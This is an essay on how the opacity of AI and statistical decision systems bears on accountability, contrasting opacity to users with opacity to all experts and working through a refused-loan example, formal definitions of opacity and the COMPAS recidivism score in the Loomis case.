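# Opacity to Users and Opacity to All Experts in AI Accountability

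## Who needs to know what about an AI system

An AI system is opaque to a person who does not know how it gets from its input to its output, so the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. A bank's customer may not know how a program scored her loan application, while the engineers who built the program can trace the score line by line. Other systems are opaque even to their own engineers, who cannot say why a particular output came out. People tend to call both situations opacity, and they usually worry about them because they want somebody to answer for what the system does. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* observes that people often express worries about opaque models as worries about accountability, but leave "accountability" vague.

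### Accountability

Many writers on AI now borrow a definition of accountability from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

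Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability, though others dispute that they belong there. In his view, the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information without commitment. The milder word "consequences" leaves room for forums such as the ombudsman, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still get a wrong put right. Publication alone does not count as accountability, because a company could post every detail of its model online and nobody in particular would have to read it, ask about it or act on it.

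In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) applied this scheme to decisions that organisations make with the help of software. They concluded that what counts as a useful account depends heavily on who is asking. A court and a regulator, for example, need different information in different formats. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses the same definition and warns against using "accountability" as a synonym for transparency or explainability.

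The actor is a person or an organisation. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot be the one who answers, as Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) note in *Follow the Norm*. Many people usually help build and run a system, so finding the right one to ask is also difficult. The literature calls this the problem of many hands.

Accountability can fail when either the forum or the actor does not understand the AI system. The forum may not know what to ask, and the actor may be unable to answer or may offer ignorance as the answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes owing an answer from deserving blame. A person can concede that something went wrong but escape blame by explaining that she could not reasonably have known. This excuse is tempting when a system is opaque, but whether it is a good one depends a lot on whether anybody could have known.

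### What there is to know

Many of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network consists of many small units, in layers, that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection, adds up the products, and sends on a number that depends on the total. A unit with three inputs computes

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the connection strengths, b is one more adjustable number, and f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative total into zero. The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. No single step here is hard to follow. A small network has thousands of weights, however, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

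Training sets a neural network's weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, comparing the output with the right answer, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. As a result, the layers come to respond to patterns that no programmer specified. In an image network, for example, the first layers may pick out edges and deeper layers may pick out faces (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Developers choose the kind of network, the learning procedure and the data, but typically not the values of the weights. For that reason, Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not wholly determine how the finished network reaches its answers.

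A person might ask about more than a model's weights. This is true, for example, of a model that a software firm built and a bank uses to score loan applications.

| What there is to know | In the case of the loan model | Who would normally have it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design choices | What "risk" means, which facts about applicants go in, what kind of network it is | The software firm; the bank knows why it bought the model |
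| Code | The programs that train and run the network | The software firm |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | The software firm; the bank too, if it runs its own copy |
| Training data | Past applicants' incomes, ages and addresses, and whether they repaid | The software firm, or a bank that supplied the data |
| Internal states during a run | The number each unit sends on while the network scores one application | Nobody, unless whoever runs the model records them |
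| Test results | Error rates on past loans, overall and for particular groups | The software firm; the bank for its own tests |
| Logs | What went in, when, what score came out, what the bank did next | The bank |

Cobbe and colleagues think problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose it is used for or in the assumptions of the people who use it. They therefore consider it a mistake to go straight to the weights and internal states, as discussions of opacity tend to do. If Cobbe and colleagues are right, a court may learn more from the first and last rows of the table than from the middle ones.

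What a person can learn about an AI system depends on their access to it. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the term from software testing and contrasts it with two richer kinds of access. White-box access lets a person see the model's weights and internal states and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, including code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test findings. Full access combines these two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for inspecting the companies that build the most capable models, would add governance records and interviews with staff, which can cover things that were never written down.

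### A refused loan

Zednik uses a loan example from earlier research by Tomsett and colleagues, which is convenient because the people in it have such different roles. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A loan officer enters her income, date of birth and home address into a neural network, which returns a risk score of 0.794. That score is too high under the bank's rules, so the officer refuses the loan. The bank is the model's deployer, the software firm that built it is the developer, the officer is a user, and the applicant is an affected person.

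The applicant knows the result and any reasons the bank gives her, but she does not see the score, the cut-off or the model. She also knows things that nobody else involved knows, for example that her income dipped because she spent a year studying, or that the bank has her old address. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) count such personal knowledge as a kind of expertise, and object to schemes that rank everyone on a line from novice to expert. If she asks for more information, she may not get it. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not get information on how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property.

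In Zednik's example, the loan officer needs to know only that the date of birth is entered year first and that 0.794 is a bad score. If the bank allows it, the officer can also re-enter the application with a higher income or a different address and see how the score changes. This is called black-box access, and it can show that the address matters but not why.

The bank's analysts can do better because they hold the logs and the record of past loans. They can check old scores against actual repayments and compare refusal rates between groups. American regulators encourage this kind of work. In April 2026 three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on banks' models with a version that covers testing, validation, monitoring and products from outside vendors. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the OCC, one of the three agencies, announced the change, a bank will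 not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance, and the guidance does not cover generative AI.

The analysts often cannot see inside a model that somebody else made. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, 46% said they only partially understood the AI they used and 34% said they understood it completely. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) attributed this largely to third-party models. The sample was small (118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*), and the firms rated themselves, so the results probably overstate their understanding. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) gave 31 July 2026 as the closing date of the next survey, with results expected by the end of the year.

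The developer has the code, the weights and the design records. Its engineers can run the applicant's data through the model again and record every internal state, or train a second model without address data and see whether the applicant does better. But they may not know what cut-off the bank set, or that the bank's officers keep mistyping dates.

An outside expert, perhaps a university researcher hired by the applicant's lawyer, has the skill to study the model but at first has no access to it. With black-box access, the expert could submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in the address and check whether addresses in districts with many immigrants get worse scores. With full access, the expert could in principle do whatever the developer's engineers can, though probably more slowly.

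None of these people can find out what pattern in the application the score rests on, even though anyone who has the weights can redo the arithmetic and get exactly 0.794 again. Zednik gives two reasons. The weights interact in ways that make their joint effect almost impossible to follow, and the patterns a network has learned often do not correspond to individual weights. If the network is large, even the developer's best engineers may be unable to explain, in terms a person could follow, why this application scored 0.794 and not 0.5. If the bank had instead used an old-fashioned scorecard, with so many points for income and so many for years at one address, anyone who had the card could have explained the refusal at once. Without seeing the card, the applicant would have understood the refusal no better than she does now.

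No one can find out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, because the bank never lent her the money. This is a gap in what we know about her rather than about the model, so it would remain even if the model were perfectly transparent.

### Liability, audit and oversight

Three tasks call for knowledge of the model.

- **Liability** settles who is to blame, and who must pay, after a system has done harm.
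- **An audit** is a systematic check, by a qualified party working from evidence, of whether a system and the organisation behind it meet a standard or live up to what the organisation claims.
- **Oversight** is the supervision of a system while it runs, by someone who can step in.

Liability involves two questions, and *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that they require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. For example, the bank might owe the applicant compensation even if no one there did anything blameworthy. An auditor of the loan model would want to know something more general than what happened to her, such as whether the model associates a foreign place of birth with high risk. The definition of an audit paraphrased above comes from Brundage and colleagues, who have much larger systems in mind, but it fits a bank's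 model well enough.

Oversight does not quite fit Bovens's account of accountability, which concerns past conduct. A manager at the bank who can overrule a refusal acts before the harm is done. The same manager will quite likely have to explain the refusal later, so a failure to understand the model can impair both the decision and the explanation.

These tasks require different people to know something about the system, and those people have very different means of finding it out. A judge has months and can call experts, while a loan officer has a few minutes with a customer across the desk. The judge may be able to order the bank to pay without understanding any of the model's weights, but the officer may be unable to make sense of a model that its developer understands completely. An assessment of opacity therefore needs to identify whose ignorance obstructs which task, because asking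 only whether the model is opaque would miss these differences.

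## Defining opacity, from one person to every possible knower

Philosophers of science mostly use two definitions of opacity from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which were written with scientific simulations in mind. A process is opaque to person X at time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at that time, roughly the parts that matter for judging its result. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

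Plain opacity is very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the example of bookbinding, since many people don't know how it is done. A bank's scorecard is also opaque to a loan applicant who hasn't seen it, but showing the applicant the card removes the opacity. Disclosure does not remove essential opacity. Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are too fast and complex to follow. He considered this new, because before the 1940s theoretical science could not automate the steps from theory to result so thoroughly that people lost all access to some of them.

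Both definitions mention a knower, but in different ways. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, distinguishes an individual level, where people differ in what they know and want to know, from a general level, where a whole population shares limits on how much information it can process. The applicant's ignorance of the scorecard is an example of the first, and everyone's inability to do a trillion multiplications by hand is an example of the second.

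### Boge and Grünke's formulas

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, put Humphreys's definitions into logical notation and added a stronger one. They use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The process, for instance one run of the loan model |
| X, t | A knower and a time |
| i | A piece of information about p |
| N(X, t) = n | X has nature n at t ("nature" covers X's mental abilities and limits) |
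| K(X, i, t) | X knows i at t |
| R(i, X, t) | i is relevant to X at t |
| ∀ and ∃ | "For every" and "there is at least one" |
| ¬, ∧, →, ↔ | "Not", "and", "if … then", "exactly when" |

Opacity to one person at one time is then

O(p, X, t) ↔ ∃i [N(X, t) = n ∧ ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)]

In words, p is opaque to X at t exactly when X has nature n and there is at least one relevant piece of information about p that X does not know. The nature n does no real work here, as Boge and Grünke admit. They carry it along because essential opacity needs it:

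O_e(p, X) ↔ ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)]

X lacks some relevant piece of information at every time that X has nature n. The left-hand side no longer includes t because the claim now covers all times.

Boge and Grünke also drop the word "impossible". They reason that what is impossible never happens, so they write that X at no time knows everything, which lets them avoid strong commitments about what impossibility is. But many possible things never happen either. An applicant who walks past the bank's scorecard every day and never reads it would satisfy their definition, although she could have learned the whole card in a few minutes. Anyone interested in accountability should keep the word "could", because whether ignorance excuses someone depends on whether they could have known.

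Their own addition is fundamental opacity:

O_f(p) ↔ ∀X ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)]

The left-hand side no longer mentions X either. Any knower, at any time, lacks something relevant. A knower who overcame her own limits would become a different sort of knower and lack something else. Boge and Grünke are not sure that any indisputable case exists. Their candidate comes from Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which an elementary particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

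### What Laplace's demon could follow

Computer programs are not opaque to every possible knower, and Boge and Grünke use Laplace's demon to explain why. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect vast enough to know both the past and the future. Boge and Grünke need only a weaker version that knows an algorithm's starting conditions, computes far faster than any human, and can account for errors that the hardware and software introduce.

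The simulation software of ATLAS, an experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory, has about a million lines of code, and translating it into machine instructions may multiply that by a hundred. Presumably no one person will ever review all of it. The demon could, because the code specifies how to get from each step to the next. Boge and Grünke therefore hold that all algorithms, including neural networks, are only contingently opaque, meaning that a mind with enough speed and memory would have no trouble with them.

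This means that nothing in a neural network is unknowable in principle. It does not help a court much, because courts rely on human experts, who lack the demon's abilities.

### What each expert misses and what all of them miss

Accountability depends on what actual people can find out, so a more useful formula would let X range over the available experts instead of every possible knower. The order of the quantifiers then matters.

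Suppose a bank's lending software has three modules, which prepare the application data, compute the score, and turn the score into a decision. Ana knows the data and scoring modules, Ben knows scoring and decisions, and Chloe knows data and decisions. The system is opaque to each of them individually, because each doesn't know one module. But two of them know each module, so together they can explain the whole program.

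Two claims that sound alike in English come apart here (both formulas leave out time and relevance, for brevity):

- Every expert misses something: ∀X ∃i ¬K(X, i)
- There is something that every expert misses: ∃i ∀X ¬K(X, i)

If all experts miss the same thing, then each expert misses something. The reverse does not follow, as the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows. A software firm that tells a court "none of our engineers understands this system" might mean either, but only the claim that they all miss the same thing gives any support to the excuse that nobody could have known.

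In Boge and Grünke's formula, the ∃ stands inside the ∀X, so it says that every knower misses something. This matters little while X ranges over every possible knower, because one of them knows everything that Ana, Ben and Chloe know between them. But the software firm may have no such person, so if X ranges only over its staff, the formula can hold even when the three together miss nothing. Humphreys seems to have seen this danger, since he wrote that "no human or group of humans" can follow most simulations, and contrasted this with science that a group divides up so that no one person understands all of it. The ATLAS software may be essentially opaque to each physicist individually, yet a hundred physicists could read ten thousand lines each.

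Modules make it possible to add people's knowledge together in this way. In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Julian Newman blames the opacity of simulations on developers who neglect good software engineering, and denies that human limits cause any of it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reply that good engineering also creates some opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the inner details of one part of a program from people working on another. Both can be right. Hiding details leaves Ana ignorant of the decision module, but it also lets Ben and Chloe master that module without learning everything else.

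Pooling knowledge does not solve every problem. Each pair of modules has an engineer who knows both, so someone can spot a mismatch between any two. But everyone might at first miss a fault that appears only when all three modules interact, though with time the engineers could probably find it. A definition of absolute opacity should therefore concern what experts could find out, not just what they already know.

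"Could" needs some care too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that nobody can test every path through a typical large program, a path being one of the many sequences of instructions that the program might execute. Experts could test any single path they chose. No particular path has to remain untested, then, but some path or other always will. To cover such cases, the formula has to consider every way of sharing out the work before it turns to what is left over:

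∀D ∃i ∀X [R(i) ∧ ¬K_D(X, i)]

X ranges over the available experts, including the developer's own, and D over the ways they could divide up the study of the system, given full access, ample time and present methods. K_D(X, i) means that X would know i by the end of a study divided according to D. A system is absolutely opaque when at least one relevant thing would stay unknown to all the available experts, however they divided the work. It is relatively opaque to a person who lacks relevant knowledge that others, alone or as a team, have or could get. The three-module program is relatively opaque to Ana but not absolutely opaque.

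"Ample time" has to mean something like years, not millennia. Durán and Formanek faced the same problem with Humphreys's word "impossible". If it means logically impossible, nothing is essentially opaque to anyone, since a person could survey a trillion steps without contradiction. If it means physically impossible, one has to specify a physical theory. They settled for a common-sense reading, on which people have finite minds and act in finite time and space. Absolute opacity also depends on present methods, so a better method can end it without any change in the system. In *Explainability of Algorithms*, Páez (2025) draws a related distinction between networks whose workings are inaccessible to any human, including their designers, and opacity that has nothing to do with technical complexity.

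### Relevant to what?

In Boge and Grünke's formulas, relevance can vary from person to person. Humphreys intended this at least for mathematical proofs, where a step may matter to one reader and be too trivial for another. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this variation makes opacity arbitrary. A loan officer who does not care how a scoring model works would have no relevant elements to know, so the model would not be opaque to him.

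Beisbart also doubts that it helps to say that the relevant elements are the computations. If a simulation is described as a handful of large steps, the steps are clearly relevant, but a scientist can easily know the outcome of each. If it is described addition by addition, nobody can know all the elements, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. The simulation does not come out as opaque in Humphreys's sense under either description.

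This is a good objection to letting each knower decide what is relevant. It is much weaker if the task determines relevance, which is why R(i) in the formula for absolute opacity no longer includes X. Suppose a court wants to know whether the bank used the applicant's old address. The relevant element is a log entry, whether or not the judge finds it interesting. If the dispute is over the bank's arithmetic, the relevant elements are the multiplications, which a computer can redo. If the applicant asks why her score was so high, the relevant elements are the patterns the network has learned, which perhaps no one can understand. The same model can therefore be transparent for one purpose and absolutely opaque for another.

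### Rival definitions

Durán and Formanek narrow Humphreys's definition. For them a process is opaque to someone who lacks access to all the steps of the justification, or cannot survey them. The justification is the chain of steps that leads from the starting assumptions to the result, and it is surveyable if it is finite and the person can check it in finite time. A person may fail because the steps come and go too quickly for her, or because she has them all in front of her and still cannot check them. Their example of a transparent process is a program that displays "hello world", written directly in machine code by someone who understands the computer's circuits. She can justify every step. She may even treat a half-adder, the small circuit that adds two binary digits, as a single step, because she already knows how it works. With a larger program this would simply take too long. (Durán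 and Formanek go on to defend computational reliabilism, on which scientists can trust a reliable simulation without following its steps.)

The loan model shows what this definition leaves out. Suppose the network has only 2,000 weights, so that scoring one application takes about 2,000 multiplications. An engineer with a calculator who spent half a minute on each would finish in two or three working days. She would have surveyed every step and confirmed the score of 0.794, but she might still have no idea why it was so high.

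Beisbart makes much the same complaint using an imaginary super-scientist called Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Susan may still not grasp how a value at one step depends on values at earlier steps, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. Beisbart adds that scientists are used to being unable to check a simulation by hand, and get around this by running the program on cases where they already know the answer. Durán and Formanek, however, were asking whether scientists may believe a simulation's results, and a correct derivation does much to justify that belief. It may do less for the refused applicant, who probably does not doubt the bank's arithmetic.

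By Beisbart's own definition, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just built it and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which predicted that the global sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why the model produced this figure is not too hard, because a scientist can cite its starting state, its equations and the evidence that the computer solves them properly. To understand why, she would also need to know how a different treatment of clouds would have changed the figure, or what would have to change for the rise to be 0.32 metres, and it is extremely difficult to work these things out.

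She could change the clouds in the model and run it again. Beisbart replies that reruns take a lot of computing time (on one type of processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needs about four hours to simulate a single month) and that they mostly teach scientists rough, qualitative rules. The loan model, by contrast, returns a new score at once, so anyone with black-box access could answer thousands of what-if questions in a morning. If fast reruns were enough for understanding, the loan officer could understand the model nearly as well as its developer does, which seems wrong. A long list of answers is probably not yet an explanation. Beisbart leaves open whether a person working together with a computer might count as the one who understands.

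Unlike Susan, Laplace's demon can compute every variation as easily as the original run, so it could answer any what-if question. If understanding takes more than answering such questions, Boge and Grünke's argument shows that the demon could follow every algorithm, but not that it would understand one.

Beisbart's definition measures opacity by how hard a method is to understand for the scientists who built it. By that measure, a scorecard locked in a safe is hardly opaque, even though the applicant knows nothing about it. The measure suits Beisbart's aim of describing methods in general. For accountability, it is better to keep Humphreys's reference to a particular knower and adopt Beisbart's interest in why outcomes arise by including those reasons among the relevant elements.

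San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, accepts Humphreys's definitions but objects to treating opacity as a yes-or-no matter. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or more opaque to her today than next year, and some processes are more opaque than others to everybody. Essential opacity sets a floor below which a given person cannot go. San Pedro's example is a pendulum, which obeys

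d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where θ is the angle from the vertical, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the length of the pendulum. For wide swings San Pedro has a computer approximate the motion step by step. For small swings sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and putting θ in its place gives an equation that a student can solve on paper:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

Here θ₀ is the pendulum's starting angle. Expert knowledge has made an opaque process transparent, although San Pedro concedes that the opacity may only have moved into that knowledge.

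Another problem is that the student has solved a different equation, with θ in place of sin θ. At ten degrees θ exceeds sin θ by about half a percent, but at ninety degrees it does so by 57 percent. A bank could similarly write a simple scorecard that agrees with its neural network about most applicants. Everyone could read the scorecard, but it might be wrong about the woman whom the bank refused. Degrees of opacity are still useful for comparing what an officer, an analyst and an engineer know about the same model. They also fit absolute opacity reasonably well. Either something relevant stays unknown to all the experts or nothing does, but the amount that stays unknown can vary.

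In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) makes the more radical criticism that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from the limits of any knower nor responds to changes in them, so those limits cannot explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvarado also objects that calling a technology opaque to somebody does not identify anything distinctive about the technology. The bookbinding example suggests that this is true of plain opacity. The stronger claim, that some opacity does not depend on the knower's limits, is hard to reconcile with Laplace's demon. If no improvement in the knower made any difference, the system would be opaque even to the demon, and it is hard to see how that could be true of a program whose every step is in the code.

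A weaker version of Alvarado's point seems right. If the same engineer studies a network with 2,000 weights and one with 200 billion, any difference in what she can follow comes from the networks. Absolute opacity accounts for this because its definition assumes that experts have full access and ample time. Whatever they still cannot find out therefore reflects the system and the existing methods for studying it.

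### Müller's three levels

In *Deep opacity in AI*, a paper mainly about privacy, Müller (2025) distinguishes shallow, standard and deep opacity. Opacity is shallow when the people affected by a system do not know how it reached its output, but the institution using it could find out. His example is a bank that rejects an application and just says "the system has decided". Opacity is standard when the programmers and analysts cannot explain the output either, which he considers typical of machine learning. Opacity is deep when no human expert could possibly remove it.

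These only partly match relative, absolute and fundamental opacity. Shallow opacity corresponds fairly well to relative opacity, though Müller's category is a bit narrower. He treats it as a matter of power, where an institution could explain itself but chooses not to. Relative opacity also includes the case of an applicant who gets a full technical explanation and cannot follow it.

Standard opacity is harder to place because Müller is not consistent about it. In one passage he writes that it concerns what experts can know "even after research", which would make it absolute. Shortly afterwards, leading up to deep opacity, he describes a system that is opaque to user and programmer "but in a way that the expert analyst can overcome". If that is still the standard kind, it may exist only because nobody has done the necessary work yet. The two passages would be compatible if experts cannot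 overcome the opacity with present methods but will with future ones, but Müller does not say this.

Deep opacity differs from fundamental opacity in its subject. Müller has in mind questions such as whether a dataset is anonymous, or what somebody could derive from it. The answers depend on methods nobody has invented yet and on other datasets that somebody may later combine with this one. A demon that could try every method on every combination of data would know the answers, so deep opacity is not fundamental in Boge and Grünke's sense. It also has little to do with how a system gets from input to output. The bank's engineers might understand their loan model completely and still be unable to promise a past customer that nobody will ever identify her in the training data.

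## Opacity to outsiders: secrecy, lack of skill and missing records

In 2016, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in machine learning, a classification that many later writers use. Organisations keep the details of their systems secret. People who get the details often lack the technical skill to follow them. The models also work at a scale and in a mathematical form that do not match human reasoning.

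Only secrecy and lack of skill are sources of opacity that depend purely on who is trying to understand the model. Those who keep a secret know it, and engineers have the skill that a loan applicant lacks. The mismatch between how a model works and how people reason can prevent even engineers from understanding it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that these sources can also combine, because a company may conceal a model that outsiders wouldn't have understood anyway.

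### Secrecy

Disclosure removes secrecy, so people mostly argue about whether a company has a good reason to refuse it. Companies usually say that competitors would copy the system and that the people it judges would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers can also use these reasons to hide their self-interest.

Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, sets three conditions for worrying that people will game a system: they must be able to change what it looks at, the change must take little money or effort, and it must not genuinely improve their standing. Someone who pays her bills on time for five years to get a better score has become a better borrower, so the bank loses nothing by telling her that payment history counts. But she could easily give her sister's address instead of her own, which would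 make her no more likely to repay. The bank therefore has some reason not to disclose how its model treats addresses. That reason doesn't apply to its refusal rates by district, which no single applicant can do much to change.

Disclosure can also be partial, or go only to certain people. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* recommends such arrangements, with a presumption in favour of further disclosure where outcomes differ strongly between social groups. Cofone's example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after an illness. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a refusal of cover won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Those who appealed may have had the strongest cases, so the true error rate could be much lower. Still, the company could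 have published both figures without revealing anything about the model. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over internal policies, training materials and staff performance records, but not the source code.

### Lack of skill

An applicant who lacks the skill to understand the system can hire an expert. This does not exactly make the system transparent to her, since she is relying on the expert's word for how it works, but it may be all that she or her lawyer needs. Experts cost money, and the bank can usually afford more expert help than she can.

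Skill is not always enough to understand a system. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) think that "illiteracy" is too narrow a name for the practical limits on what people can find out. A competent engineer may face too many weights and connections to examine, and if the developer retrains the model every few weeks, a new version may replace it before she finishes her review. More time or more colleagues would help with some of this, and to that extent the opacity is still relative.

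### Records that nobody kept

Cobbe and colleagues add another source, unwitting opacity, in which the people who design, buy and run a system do not think to record things that a court or regulator will later want to know. Perhaps nobody at the bank wrote down why it set the cut-off where it did, or which version of the model it was running in March. This kind of opacity can arise without any secrecy and even when the model is easy to understand.

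Better record-keeping can prevent opacity caused by missing records, but only for future decisions. A court can order a bank to open its files, but this doesn't recover records the bank never kept. If the bank didn't record why it chose a cut-off score, the opacity is relative while someone can still ask the staff who set it. Once they have left or forgotten, it may become absolute, even if the model is a simple scorecard. If the bank deleted the version of the model that scored an applicant, no expert can run the applicant's data through it again.

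Some cases that look like deep technical problems are partly problems of missing records. Wood and Rebera class a system that can rewrite its own program while running as opaque in principle, because afterwards nobody can be certain which code was running. A saved copy of each version would show which code was running, though not necessarily why it did what it did.

Even complete records can leave a system opaque to outsiders. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation can obscure a system by releasing too much information, or the wrong kind, either deliberately or because it did not consider who would read it. For example, forty thousand pages of logs may be of little use to a regulator.

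### The COMPAS score

The best-known case of opacity through secrecy is COMPAS, a tool that American courts and prisons use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. It gives scores from 1 to 10, and *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* lists 8 and above as "high". By 2018 American authorities had used it on more than a million people, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

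Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation and imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing in part that he could not challenge the tool's scientific validity because its developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret.

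Loomis lost in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016). The judges reasoned that he could see his scores, check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record that came with them, and argue that other information proved the scores wrong. They added that the trial judge had seen the same copy, but neither of them knew how the developer weighed the factors. The court did limit the use of COMPAS. Risk scores may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and each report must include a warning to the judge that the developer has withheld how it weighs the factors. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

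The weak point in the court's reasoning is that checking the answers is not the same as checking the score. Northpointe published the form of its formula for violent crime without the numbers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce it, and with subscripts to tell the weights apart it comes to this:

raw score = −w₁ (age) − w₂ (age at first arrest) + w₃ (history of violence) + w₄ (vocation and education) + w₅ (history of noncompliance)

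The last three terms are subscales, which condense 26 questionnaire items into three numbers. A final step turns the raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with other people's scores.

Suppose a clerk enters one violent offence too many, which raises the history-of-violence subscale by d. The raw score is then too high by w₃ × d. Someone at Northpointe could calculate this in a minute and see whether the final score changes. The defendant may know about the clerk's mistake, but he doesn't know w₃ or how the answers combine to give d. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, ran into this problem after he was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Rudin and colleagues report that he found the error in his data but could not show that it had affected the score.

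A person can understand the whole COMPAS formula. It adds up five terms, and Rudin and colleagues stress that COMPAS is not a product of modern machine learning. The long questionnaire makes typing errors likely and hard to spot, but anyone with the weights and scoring rules could trace a score from start to finish.

### What outsiders found

Researchers without access to the formula compared COMPAS with much simpler models. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which they described as having 137 features. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items assess offenders' needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. The company also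 suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their model on the same data, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

A later replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, compared its own statistical model with COMPAS on the COMPAS dataset. COMPAS was right 65% of the time and the other model 68%. Rudin and colleagues cite several other simple models that do as well as complicated ones, some short enough for a judge to memorise.

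These results are strong evidence against the claim that courts had to accept a secret formula to get accurate predictions. They do not show how COMPAS works or why Loomis's own scores were high, because two equally accurate models can still disagree about particular people.

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of the formula from the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They looked for people of each age who had no earlier arrests and apparently nothing else that would raise their score. For these people, the subscales should add nothing and age at first arrest is the same as current age, so the lowest score at each age should depend only on age. These lowest scores lay on a curve, not on the straight line they should follow according to Northpointe's documentation. Rudin and colleagues estimated that the general score falls by 0.056 a year up to the age of about 33,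 by 0.032 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that.

If they are right, their work casts doubt on a well-known finding by the news organisation ProPublica that Black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal record. ProPublica's analysis assumed the straight line. Rudin and colleagues suspect that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, after properly allowing for these factors. (ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, which is a separate claim.) Rudin and colleagues admit that nobody outside the company can check their reconstruction. They also found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible score, and could not tell whether somebody had mistyped the data. An employee with access to the formula could presumably have settled much of this quickly.

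### When the deployer is an outsider too

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012, but the state did not know exactly how it worked either. Its lawyers told the court that COMPAS compared men with men and women with women. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. Because the method was secret, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin could not establish who was right. It ruled that using gender was acceptable either way.

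Judge Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Over her dissent, the court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy. Northpointe would probably have left out the weights to protect its trade secret, but the brief could still have helped the court understand the tool.

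When a bank buys its loan model from a software firm, an applicant can question the bank, but the bank cannot explain the score. The software firm may be able to say more, but the applicant has no dealings with it. If the firm built its product on another company's model, the firm is also an outsider to that model, and each company can truthfully say that another has the answer.

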